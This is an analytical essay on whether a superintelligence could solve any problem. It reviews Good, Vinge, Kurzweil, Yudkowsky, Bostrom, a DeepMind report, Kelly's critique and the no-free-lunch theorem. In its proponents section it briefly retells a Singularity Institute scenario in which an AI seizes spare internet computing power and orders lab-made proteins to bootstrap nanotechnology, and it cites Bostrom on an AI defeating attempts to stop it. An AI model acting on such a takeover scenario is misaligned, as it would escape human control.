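# The idea that a superintelligent AI could solve any problem

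## The singularity and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Many people who expect one think it will come from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI is better at making the next, until AI far exceeds human ability. In common use, "the singularity" means the period of very fast change that this process would bring. People discussing the subject often go further and imagine that the resulting AI could solve any problem and win any contest. This claim of unlimited ability is much stronger than the claim that an AI could outdo people. The writers who first argued for an intelligence explosion defended the weaker claim, although some of their phrases suggest the stronger one.

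### Good's argument

The idea is older than its name. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to outstrip human powers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists that passage among the early statements, next to a first version of the explosion argument that the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1959. Good had worked with Turing on early computer designs. The version that later writers quote is the one by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It grew out of talks he gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963, according to his own note, which the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. Most of the paper concerns how a brain might store memory and meaning. The argument itself takes up a single paragraph, and it runs as follows:

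1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", held that it would "unquestionably" follow, and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

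The first such machine could improve on its own design almost by definition, since people designed it and it is a better designer than they are. There is a small gap in this argument, because Good compares the machine with any single person, while computers are the work of large teams. We need a further premise to conclude that the improvements keep coming and do not shrink from one round to the next. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) remarks that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionable". He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain kind, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

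Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, uses a number from nuclear physics to show how much the outcome depends on the rate at which improvements in an AI lead to further improvements. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Similarly, the intelligence explosion fizzles if the rate of further improvement is below one. A rate slightly above one gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and only a rate well above one gives the explosion Good described. Good's paragraph includes no estimate of that rate.

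The argument concludes that machines would leave people "far behind", which would still be true if the machines stopped improving at some high level. None of its premises concerns which problems have solutions.

The passage ends with its best-known claim, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations, including Yudkowsky's, often leave out this condition. On this view, people could leave inventing to a machine that does it better than they do and remains under their control. The claim does not address whether the machine could invent everything anyone might want. Good was hopeful as well as worried. He opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than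 not that someone would do so within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

### Vinge's horizon

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, his colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

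Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He prepared the essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that are "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

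Vinge expected rapid change because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to take place in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations faster still would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals, and would create more intelligent successors on a shorter timescale. This argument is close to Good's, but Vinge added that prediction would fail at the singularity, the point where "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers, whose trade is extrapolation, already felt an opaque wall across the future.

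Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. To illustrate the first, he argued that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that sets him free. To illustrate the second, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he evidently doubted it. If he was right, speed alone would leave some problems out of reach, and a strongly superhuman mind might also face problems it could not solve, though harder ones.

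Vinge was less careful with his language than with his distinctions. He imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods", and ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond the scale of human comprehension. The word "God" blurs the difference between a mind that people can't comprehend and one that can do anything. Vinge did allow that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Progress in chips would then level off, and the world would have very powerful machines but no intelligence explosion.

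### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" more broadly. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defines it as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he described in an earlier essay of the same name (Kurzweil, 2001). Under this law, each advance provides tools for the next, so technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. On that basis, the twentieth century achieved about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and the twenty-first would achieve about twenty thousand.

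In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every bound, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero. An exponential curve has no such point, because its value at any given date is finite. Kurzweil made this clear in 2005 and again in 2024 in *The Singularity is Nearer*, where he calls the word a metaphor for people's present inability to comprehend such a radical shift. He places the event around 2045. The mathematical sense of the term therefore doesn't support the idea of infinite ability, at least in the work of its best-known user.

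Other sentences in the 2005 chapter do sound like claims of unlimited ability. Kurzweil wrote that machines will be able to "augment their own capacities without limit", and that by the end of the century the nonbiological part of intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. The first phrase is narrower in context, because he was contrasting machines with brains, which have to fit inside a skull. A few pages later he describes a limit, though a remote one. He expects intelligence to grow until it comes close to "saturating" the nearby matter and energy, meaning that it uses them for computation about as well as physics allows. After that it can only spread outwards, though he also hoped that the speed of light might turn out to have exceptions. The intelligence in his account belongs to a civilisation in which people have merged with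 their technology, not to a single machine separate from them.

The chapter includes a calculation, based only on thinking time, that shows where the idea of very fast problem-solving comes from. It starts with 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium for them. They would use some of that time to make themselves more intelligent, and once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress.

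### Three ideas under one word

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several claims, and Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste". In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation that supported his work, he separated three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
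|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, AI included, will arrive. | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | To know what a smarter mind would do, one would have to be as smart. The future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vinge |
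| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology. Technology that improves intelligence closes the loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits. | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims, as Yudkowsky pointed out, tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might predict what 2099 will be like by extending today's curve of computer power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The event-horizon school holds that nobody can predict what happens after that point. The forecast also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, in which progress no longer follows the old curve once faster minds are doing the work.

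Fast change can also happen without smarter minds. Yudkowsky cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, supplying skilled labour as fast as factories can build hardware. The world economy in the model doubles within months. Many people would call that a singularity, though no agent in the model is smarter than an existing human.

The idea of a mind that can do anything comes mainly from the intelligence explosion. Accelerating change describes a whole civilisation and needs no single mind. The event-horizon claim, at full strength, contradicts the idea, because anyone who holds that nothing about a smarter mind is predictable cannot predict that it will solve every problem. In looser talk, though, people easily move from "we cannot know what it could do" to "there is nothing it could not do". An intelligence explosion centres on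 a mind whose ability grows through its own work. Good's argument includes no point at which the growth ends, and it is easy to conclude that no such point exists. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in 2007. His strong claim was that the process would create minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones and would then run into physical limits.

### Forecasts and systems in late 2026

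As of October 2026, companies are trying to build such systems, and some of the forecast dates are near. Vinge's forecast period ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. Kurzweil estimates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2005, after inflation. By 2024, large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini could also turn plain instructions into computer code, and developers have released stronger models since. Because AI systems are themselves software, writing code is the most direct way for machines to take up the work in Good's second premise, the design of machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, through better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. AI is expected to take over the software loop first and chip production last. The software loop also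 has the shortest time lags, since it depends on training new models, while chip production has the longest, since it depends on building new factories.

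## Better than any human, or able to solve anything

Machines have outdone people at single tasks for decades. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, a guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists calculation, chess, searching large databanks and detecting underwater mines. A superintelligence would outdo people at nearly everything. That is a much bigger claim, but it is still a comparison with people, unlike the claim that a machine could solve any problem. The idea of a mind as good as any mind could be falls between the two.

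### Three claims tested on three tasks

Superhuman ability at a task means doing better than the best human or human team. Best possible ability means doing as well as any reasoner could with the same information, resources and time. Unlimited ability means being able to solve any problem or reach any goal.

A machine with unlimited ability would also have the best possible ability, but most other inferences from one claim to another fail. A chess program can beat every human and still lose to a better program, so superhuman play is not necessarily the best possible play. If people already do a task perfectly, a machine can reach the best possible performance without outperforming them.

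| Task | Superhuman ability | Best possible ability | Unlimited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Out of reach, because careful adults already play perfectly | Never losing | Beating an opponent who makes no mistakes |
| Curing a disease | Finding a cure sooner than the best research teams | Finding a cure as soon as the available data, laboratories and time allow, which may be never | Curing the disease regardless of what data and time there are |
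| Predicting the weather in a month | Somewhat better odds than the best forecasters give | The best odds that any reasoner could work out from the available measurements | Naming the hour at which it will rain |

Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with a careful adult. A computer can confirm this by checking every order in which two players can fill the nine squares, of which there are at most 362,880. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the game as an example of a task with little headroom, which is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance.

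Headroom can also be small because a task is so hard that even a superintelligence could not do it well. Weather is the standard example. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on past records for the same place. A forecast for next month can therefore only give odds. A better reasoner with better instruments might make those odds slightly more accurate.

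Curing a disease is different, because nobody knows how much better than humans a reasoner could be at it. If a cure exists and people have missed it, there is clearly room to do better. But even the best possible reasoner is limited by the information available, and could fail for years if nobody has made the decisive measurement. Only unlimited ability would guarantee a cure. Many hopes for superintelligence concern tasks like this, so a claim about them can sound modest to one reader and absurd to another.

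### Definitions of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect far better than the best human minds in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excluded Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it was good only at chess and even there not vastly better than the best humans. He also excluded the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can, because it is not integrated enough to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it, for example. The definition compares a superintelligence with individual human brains and does not specify whether there is any limit to what it can do.

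*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher standard by comparing the machine with whole organisations. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the number in a specialised research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. The ASI must also finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are assumed to have only the technology and textbooks of 2010. Otherwise they could spend the decade building a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, and no machine would ever count as better than people.

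The experts in this comparison would do hundreds of thousands of years of work between them, and the machine would surpass their result within a year. That would make the machine superhuman, but it does not mean it could solve every problem. If the experts failed to cure a disease, a machine that also failed but got further would have outperformed them.

Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a second definition, under which a machine is superintelligent once a large group of humans cannot improve its performance. They thought this might set a much higher bar, because people become more capable when they use AI as a tool. They also worried that readers would take the definition to mean that people were no longer needed, although people would still have to direct the machine towards results they find useful.

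The same report gives a formal version of best possible ability. It uses a measure called universal intelligence, devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who helped write the report. An agent's score is its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI scores highest. No computer can run AIXI, so Genewein and colleagues treat it as an upper limit that real machines can approach but not reach. AIXI does best only on average, so another agent may earn more reward in a particular environment.

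The report also states that a superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and it includes a table of limits from physics, complexity theory and logic. Genewein and colleagues caution that these limits do not easily settle whether a particular feat is possible, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. A person can therefore expect a superintelligence to cure ageing without claiming that its ability is unlimited, and anyone who doubts that it could needs more evidence than the table.

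Heninger and Johnson take the opposite extreme, a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power, memory and bandwidth, constrained only by the laws of physics. They chose this case because any limit that holds for such a mind also holds for every weaker one. Its ability would be the best possible but still limited, because it would lack any information that nobody can measure.

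Heads of companies tend to describe the results they expect from a superintelligence more than the system itself. In 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a philosopher's draft book chapter, quotes him as an example of the extraordinary claims that have become mainstream. Altman's examples are specific feats, and he could be right about them even if a superintelligence had many limits. Discovering all of physics is the boldest of the three, since it assumes that physics can be completed and that the evidence needed to complete it can be obtained.

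### From the best mind to almost any outcome

A writer can start with a definition like Bostrom's and end up with something that sounds like unlimited ability. Bostrom's own paper of 2003 is a good example because it is short and the steps are easy to see:

1. A superintelligence vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.
2. It would therefore be much better at research than any human, and possibly better than all humans together.
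3. The first superintelligence would likely develop, and speedily, any technology that people can now foresee. Bostrom's examples include the elimination of ageing and disease, the revival of people frozen after death, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely.
4. Quite possibly it would have no rival. It could then bring about "almost any possible outcome" and defeat any attempt to stop it.
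5. It is hard to think of any problem that it could not solve, or at least help people solve.

The first two steps compare the machine with people, while the third concerns what can be done in the world and how quickly. Getting from "better at medicine than any doctor" to "eliminates disease" requires two more premises, that there are cures people have missed and that the evidence for them can be obtained quickly. The fourth step also requires that nobody else has a comparable machine or some other way to resist. Bostrom did not argue for these premises at length, and he warned readers that he could offer at most a "cartoonish sketch" in a few pages.

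With its qualifications, the list does not amount to a claim of unlimited ability, since an outcome that physics forbids is not a possible outcome. The fifth statement is even weaker than it looks, because helping is enough to satisfy it. A superintelligence could help forecast next month's weather by giving slightly more accurate odds, and a search engine already helps with most problems.

The qualifications are easy to lose, and Bostrom dropped some himself. In the next sentence he wrote that a superintelligence equipped with advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, would be capable of eliminating disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering of all kinds. He left out the word "likely" here, but nobody had such nanotechnology, and the only reason to expect the machine to have it was the third step, where he had included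 the word. A reader who remembers only the conclusion will think the machine could do nearly anything.

### Strong statements by proponents, and their disclaimers

Some proponents came closer than Bostrom to claiming unlimited ability. In an early essay, Yudkowsky wrote that there are no hard problems, only problems that are hard for a certain level of intelligence, and that a substantial step upwards would make all of them obvious. Taken literally, this claims unlimited ability, at least for problems of thought. Kurzweil has written that he took a similar philosophy from the adventure novels of his childhood, that whatever difficulty people face, they can find an idea that will let them prevail. DeepMind used to describe its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, though its own researchers now reject a literal reading of that slogan.

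The most detailed scenario comes from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quotes it in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. In the scenario, an AI smarter than any human takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. In a few more hours it works out how artificial proteins fold, and it emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make custom proteins. A courier delivers the proteins two days later. When mixed together, they self-assemble into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

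The AI in this story has to wait for a courier and depends on laboratories that other people run, so it is not all-powerful. The story is extreme in its speed, which requires the first design to work without a long series of failed experiments. The institute also wrote that humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly took this as evidence of "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. That is a fair reading, but the passage doesn't show that the institute believed a superintelligence could do anything, since a problem that humans could solve in a few centuries is by definition solvable.

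Michael Anissimov, a supporter of the singularity idea, was more guarded in *Think Twice* (2013), his reply to Kelly. He argued that nobody can be confident either way about whether a superintelligence would give people indefinite lifespans, because a lesser intelligence cannot place definite limits on what a higher one can achieve, except perhaps the limits of physics. A medieval peasant, for example, would have thought a freight train very difficult to achieve.

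This is reasonable for ageing, where people know too little to judge. It fails as a general principle, because people can prove some limits on a mind without being as clever as it is. A child can work through tic-tac-toe and show that no intelligence can force a win. That proof is mathematical and doesn't depend on physics. The principle also makes it easy to conclude that there are no limits just because we don't know them, a mistake Anissimov himself avoided.

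Disclaimers appeared early on. *Singularity Analysis*, an early essay apparently also by Yudkowsky, rejects "Singularity-worship" and predicts that an AI's self-improvement will get stuck if the AI doesn't understand its own architecture. Yudkowsky's most recent statement of his view is in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. Its short answer is "very smart", and its longer answer is that machines could come close to the limits of physical possibility, which implies that there are limits.

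They illustrate this with a calculation about speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If a computer needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, then at a billion switches a second it could still do the work of a million firings a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this figure as a lower bound on what physics permits. The calculation covers only how quickly a machine could think, not which problems thinking can solve. In the same text they argue that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being strongly superior on just one or two dimensions, which would make little sense as an argument if they assumed that its abilities would be unlimited.

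### Kelly's five assumptions

In 2017 Kelly broadened his attack. He listed five assumptions that he found hidden in the scenario of a superhuman AI taking over, said that none of them was based on evidence, and countered with five "heresies".

| Assumption that Kelly attributes to believers | His alternative |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. |
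| 2. People will make AIs into a general-purpose intelligence like their own. | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs. |
| 3. People can make human intelligence in silicon. | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other media. |
| 4. Intelligence can expand without limit. | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. |
| 5. An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems. | Intelligence is only one factor in progress. |

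Some proponents do assume that general-purpose minds are possible. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority over humans in practically every field, and DeepMind's requires it in virtually all tasks. People disagree about whether one mind could be that good at everything.

Kelly's objection to the assumption about silicon is less relevant. He argues that a mind running on silicon would not think like a human one, but a machine can have superhuman ability without thinking as people do. Bostrom's definition applies to any kind of hardware, and he had already written that an artificial mind might differ greatly from a human mind in its structure and motives.

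Kelly asked AI experts about the claim that AI is improving exponentially, and they agreed that there was no measure of intelligence to support it. Kurzweil, the best-known believer in exponential progress, replied that AI improves by levels, and that each further level takes exponentially more computing and more complex algorithms. On this view, the effort grows exponentially while AI improves one level at a time, so Kurzweil did not hold the assumption as Kelly had stated it.

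Kelly's statement that there was "zero evidence" is now out of date, though an exponential rise in intelligence remains unproven. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They also cite the International AI Safety Report's finding that progress on many benchmarks has accelerated, which suggests that ability has recently grown faster than linearly. They leave open whether future growth will be linear, exponential or something in between.

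Kelly argues that intelligence is presumably finite, because scientists know of no infinite physical quantity. Most of the proponents would agree. Yudkowsky's explosion and Kurzweil's growth both run into physical limits, and DeepMind's scale has a highest level. The disagreement is about where the limit lies. Kelly asks why humans could not already be at or just below the maximum. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if many AIs work together. They point out that computers can think faster, remember more, make perfect copies of themselves and share what each copy learns, and that these advantages grow with more computing power. Kelly's argument from finite quantities does not count against this view, because a finite limit can still be very far above human ability.

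The last assumption, that a superintelligence can solve most of our problems, fairly describes what Bostrom, Altman and the Singularity Institute expected. But later in the essay Kelly attacks the stronger view that a "near-infinite" intelligence can quickly solve the major unsolved problems, and by the end he is describing an "instant god" that solves them in a flash. The institute's two-day scenario comes close to "instant", but none of these proponents described the machine's intelligence as nearly infinite. Kelly's essay moves towards unlimited ability much as Bostrom's paper does, except that Kelly attributes the stronger claim to his opponents.

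Kelly's earlier post argues more carefully and more effectively against the idea of unlimited ability. In 2008 he accepted that people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, perhaps well before 2045, and disputed only what people infer from that. He said "not much" would happen the day after such a machine appeared, because experiments take time. By 2017 he was calling "smarter than humans" meaningless, which gives proponents a different point to dispute and draws attention away from the inference.

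Other critics also attribute strong views to people they don't name. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* says that many enthusiasts seem to have in mind an entity with the maximum possible intelligence on every dimension, which might be able to solve any soluble problem. The word "soluble" makes this a description of the best possible ability. The chapter quotes Bostrom's definition and Altman's predictions, but these support only the weaker claim that the machine would be far better than people. Heninger and Johnson write more cautiously that people often implicitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. Claims about unstated assumptions are hard to test, but Bostrom's five steps show how such an assumption can enter an argument that nobody would defend in its strongest form.

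### The comparison with religion

Kelly concluded that a superhuman AI is currently a religious idea, not a scientific one. He compared it to Superman, and its believers to the cargo cults of Micronesia. During the Second World War, aircraft dropped food and goods on isolated islands there, and some islanders then formed cults that prayed for the planes to return. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the programmer Maciej Cegłowski have also criticized superintelligence as a stand-in for a god. At the start of *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, in Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan compares Yudkowsky's beliefs with the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, and finds both preposterous.

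The comparison involves two criticisms, one about the machine and one about the believers. The first is that people credit the machine with a god's powers. Proponents have encouraged this criticism with their language, as Vinge did when he imagined a universe full of benevolent gods. The criticism applies to Yudkowsky's early remark that all problems would become obvious, but not to the DeepMind report, which explicitly denies omniscience and omnipotence, or to a definition that only requires the machine to outperform a large team of experts.

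The charge against the believers is that they expect the machine without evidence. This could be true even if they expected a modest machine, so it has to be judged separately. The cargo cults are an odd comparison, because the aircraft and the goods were real. The islanders' mistake, in Kelly's telling, was to wait for a delivery whose causes they didn't understand. Some people may well be waiting for superintelligence in that way, but Genewein and colleagues are not. They set out four routes by which AI might get from human level to superintelligence, list what could slow or stop progress on each, and ask for measurements that would show which is happening. If they are wrong, evidence could show it.

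A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Near the end of his essay, Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero, and he agreed with the aim of making AI friendly. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else. His disagreement with the people he calls believers is then about how likely superhuman AI is, and likening them to a cargo cult does not help settle that.

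## Whether one mind can be best at everything

### Intelligence with many dimensions

If a superintelligence is a mind that outdoes people in practically every field, there must be some way to compare minds across fields, and Kelly denies that there is one. He thinks people mistakenly picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals near the bottom of the scale and a superintelligence above the top. If that were right, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but they have no such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly expects AIs to have a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. He compares them with physical machines, which as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, although no single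 machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He left open whether intelligence has one dimension or many, and argued that "smarter than humans" has a meaning either way. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten, because each beats him at every one of those skills. A machine that surpassed people on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than they are in the same sense.

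The reply works only when one side leads on every dimension. If a machine is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others, the ranking depends on how much each dimension counts. Felten thought this was true of machines and people when he wrote, and that machines would pass people gradually, on one dimension after another. A commenter on the post added that coaches know which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but it is less clear that anyone has such a list for intelligence.

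*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews several lists of mental abilities that psychologists have proposed. Thurstone counted seven primary mental abilities, and Guilford counted 120. Spearman emphasised that people who do well at one kind of mental test tend to do well at others, which he attributed to a general factor, *g*. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it. These correlations come from tests of humans, however, and a machine's abilities need not be correlated in the same way.

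### The no-free-lunch theorem

Kelly also argues from engineering that no design can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will be worse at each task than a specialist. Critics of superintelligence often support this kind of claim with a theorem.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for good solutions. There is a finite set of points, and a function *f* gives each point a value from another finite set. A search algorithm *a* looks up one value at a time. It chooses each new point on the basis of the points and values it has already seen, and it never counts the same point twice. After *m* steps it has an ordered list of *m* values, *d*. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, and for every *m* and *d*, the theorem states:

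Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂), where both sums run over every possible function *f*.

P is the probability that the algorithm obtains the list *d* when it searches *f* for *m* steps. Any measure of success based only on the list of values therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including one that searches at random. The theorem does not cover other measures, such as running time.

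The smallest interesting case has two points, A and B, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. Suppose the aim is to find a 1.

| Value at A | Value at B | Values seen when searching A first | Values seen when searching B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four lists in a different order. Each search finds a 1 at the first step for two of the functions, at the second step for one, and never for the fourth. Tossing a coin to choose the first point gives the same average.

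The searches tie because, over all four functions, the value at A carries no information about the value at B. Of the two functions with a 1 at A, one has a 1 at B and the other has a 0. With any number of points, each unseen point takes each possible value in equally many of the functions that fit what an algorithm has seen. No algorithm can learn from experience under these conditions, so a good learner has no advantage over a bad one.

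### Using the theorem against superintelligence

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, used the theorem in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* to argue that general intelligence does not exist, because no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. In his view, every intelligence is specialised, and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

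The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a more cautious argument in the same year, in an essay he has since updated on his blog, The Intrinsic Perspective. He acknowledges that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, so he relies instead on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", which holds that adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment, which would have to resist heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks such an organism could be defined but not built, and that the same is true of a single network that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination. He also cites research by Julian Togelius, who tested simple AIs on a range of computer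 games and found none that did well on all of them.

Chollet's version depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. Almost all functions on a large set of points are patternless, like a table of random digits, but the problems people want solved have patterns. Wolpert and Macready themselves show that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, they conclude that an algorithm must exploit knowledge of the particular problem to do better than random search.

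Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the points always produces a function in the set. Removing the function with a 0 at A and a 1 at B from the table leaves a set that is not closed. Searching A first then finds a 1 immediately for two of the three remaining functions, while searching B first does so for only one.

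Sets that meet the condition are extremely rare. There are 1,024 functions that assign one of two values to each of ten points. They form about 10³⁰⁸ sets, of which only 2,047 are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint think it unlikely that the classes of problems people face in practice are closed in this way. In a real landscape, for instance, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would destroy that pattern. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that such results fail for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. Goldblum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that real-world learning problems share a good deal of structure and that neural networks are well suited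 to it.

This does not answer Hoel, whose principle concerns trade-offs in real systems. But a trade-off is unavoidable only for a system that already makes the best use of its resources. One of Hoel's readers pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader wrote that there may be a boundary at which any gain in one ability worsens another, but that humans could be a long way from it. Hoel's list also requires perfection. A network that played both Go and poker better than any person would be superhuman at both, even if it played neither perfectly.

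Hoel has since acknowledged that a single AI can now do very well at several tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime but still considers true superintelligence impossible.

### Universal intelligence

Ranking minds that lead in different places requires weights, and Legg and Hutter proposed a set. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version, universal intelligence, is a weighted sum:

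Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into a choice of the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
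- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit of program.

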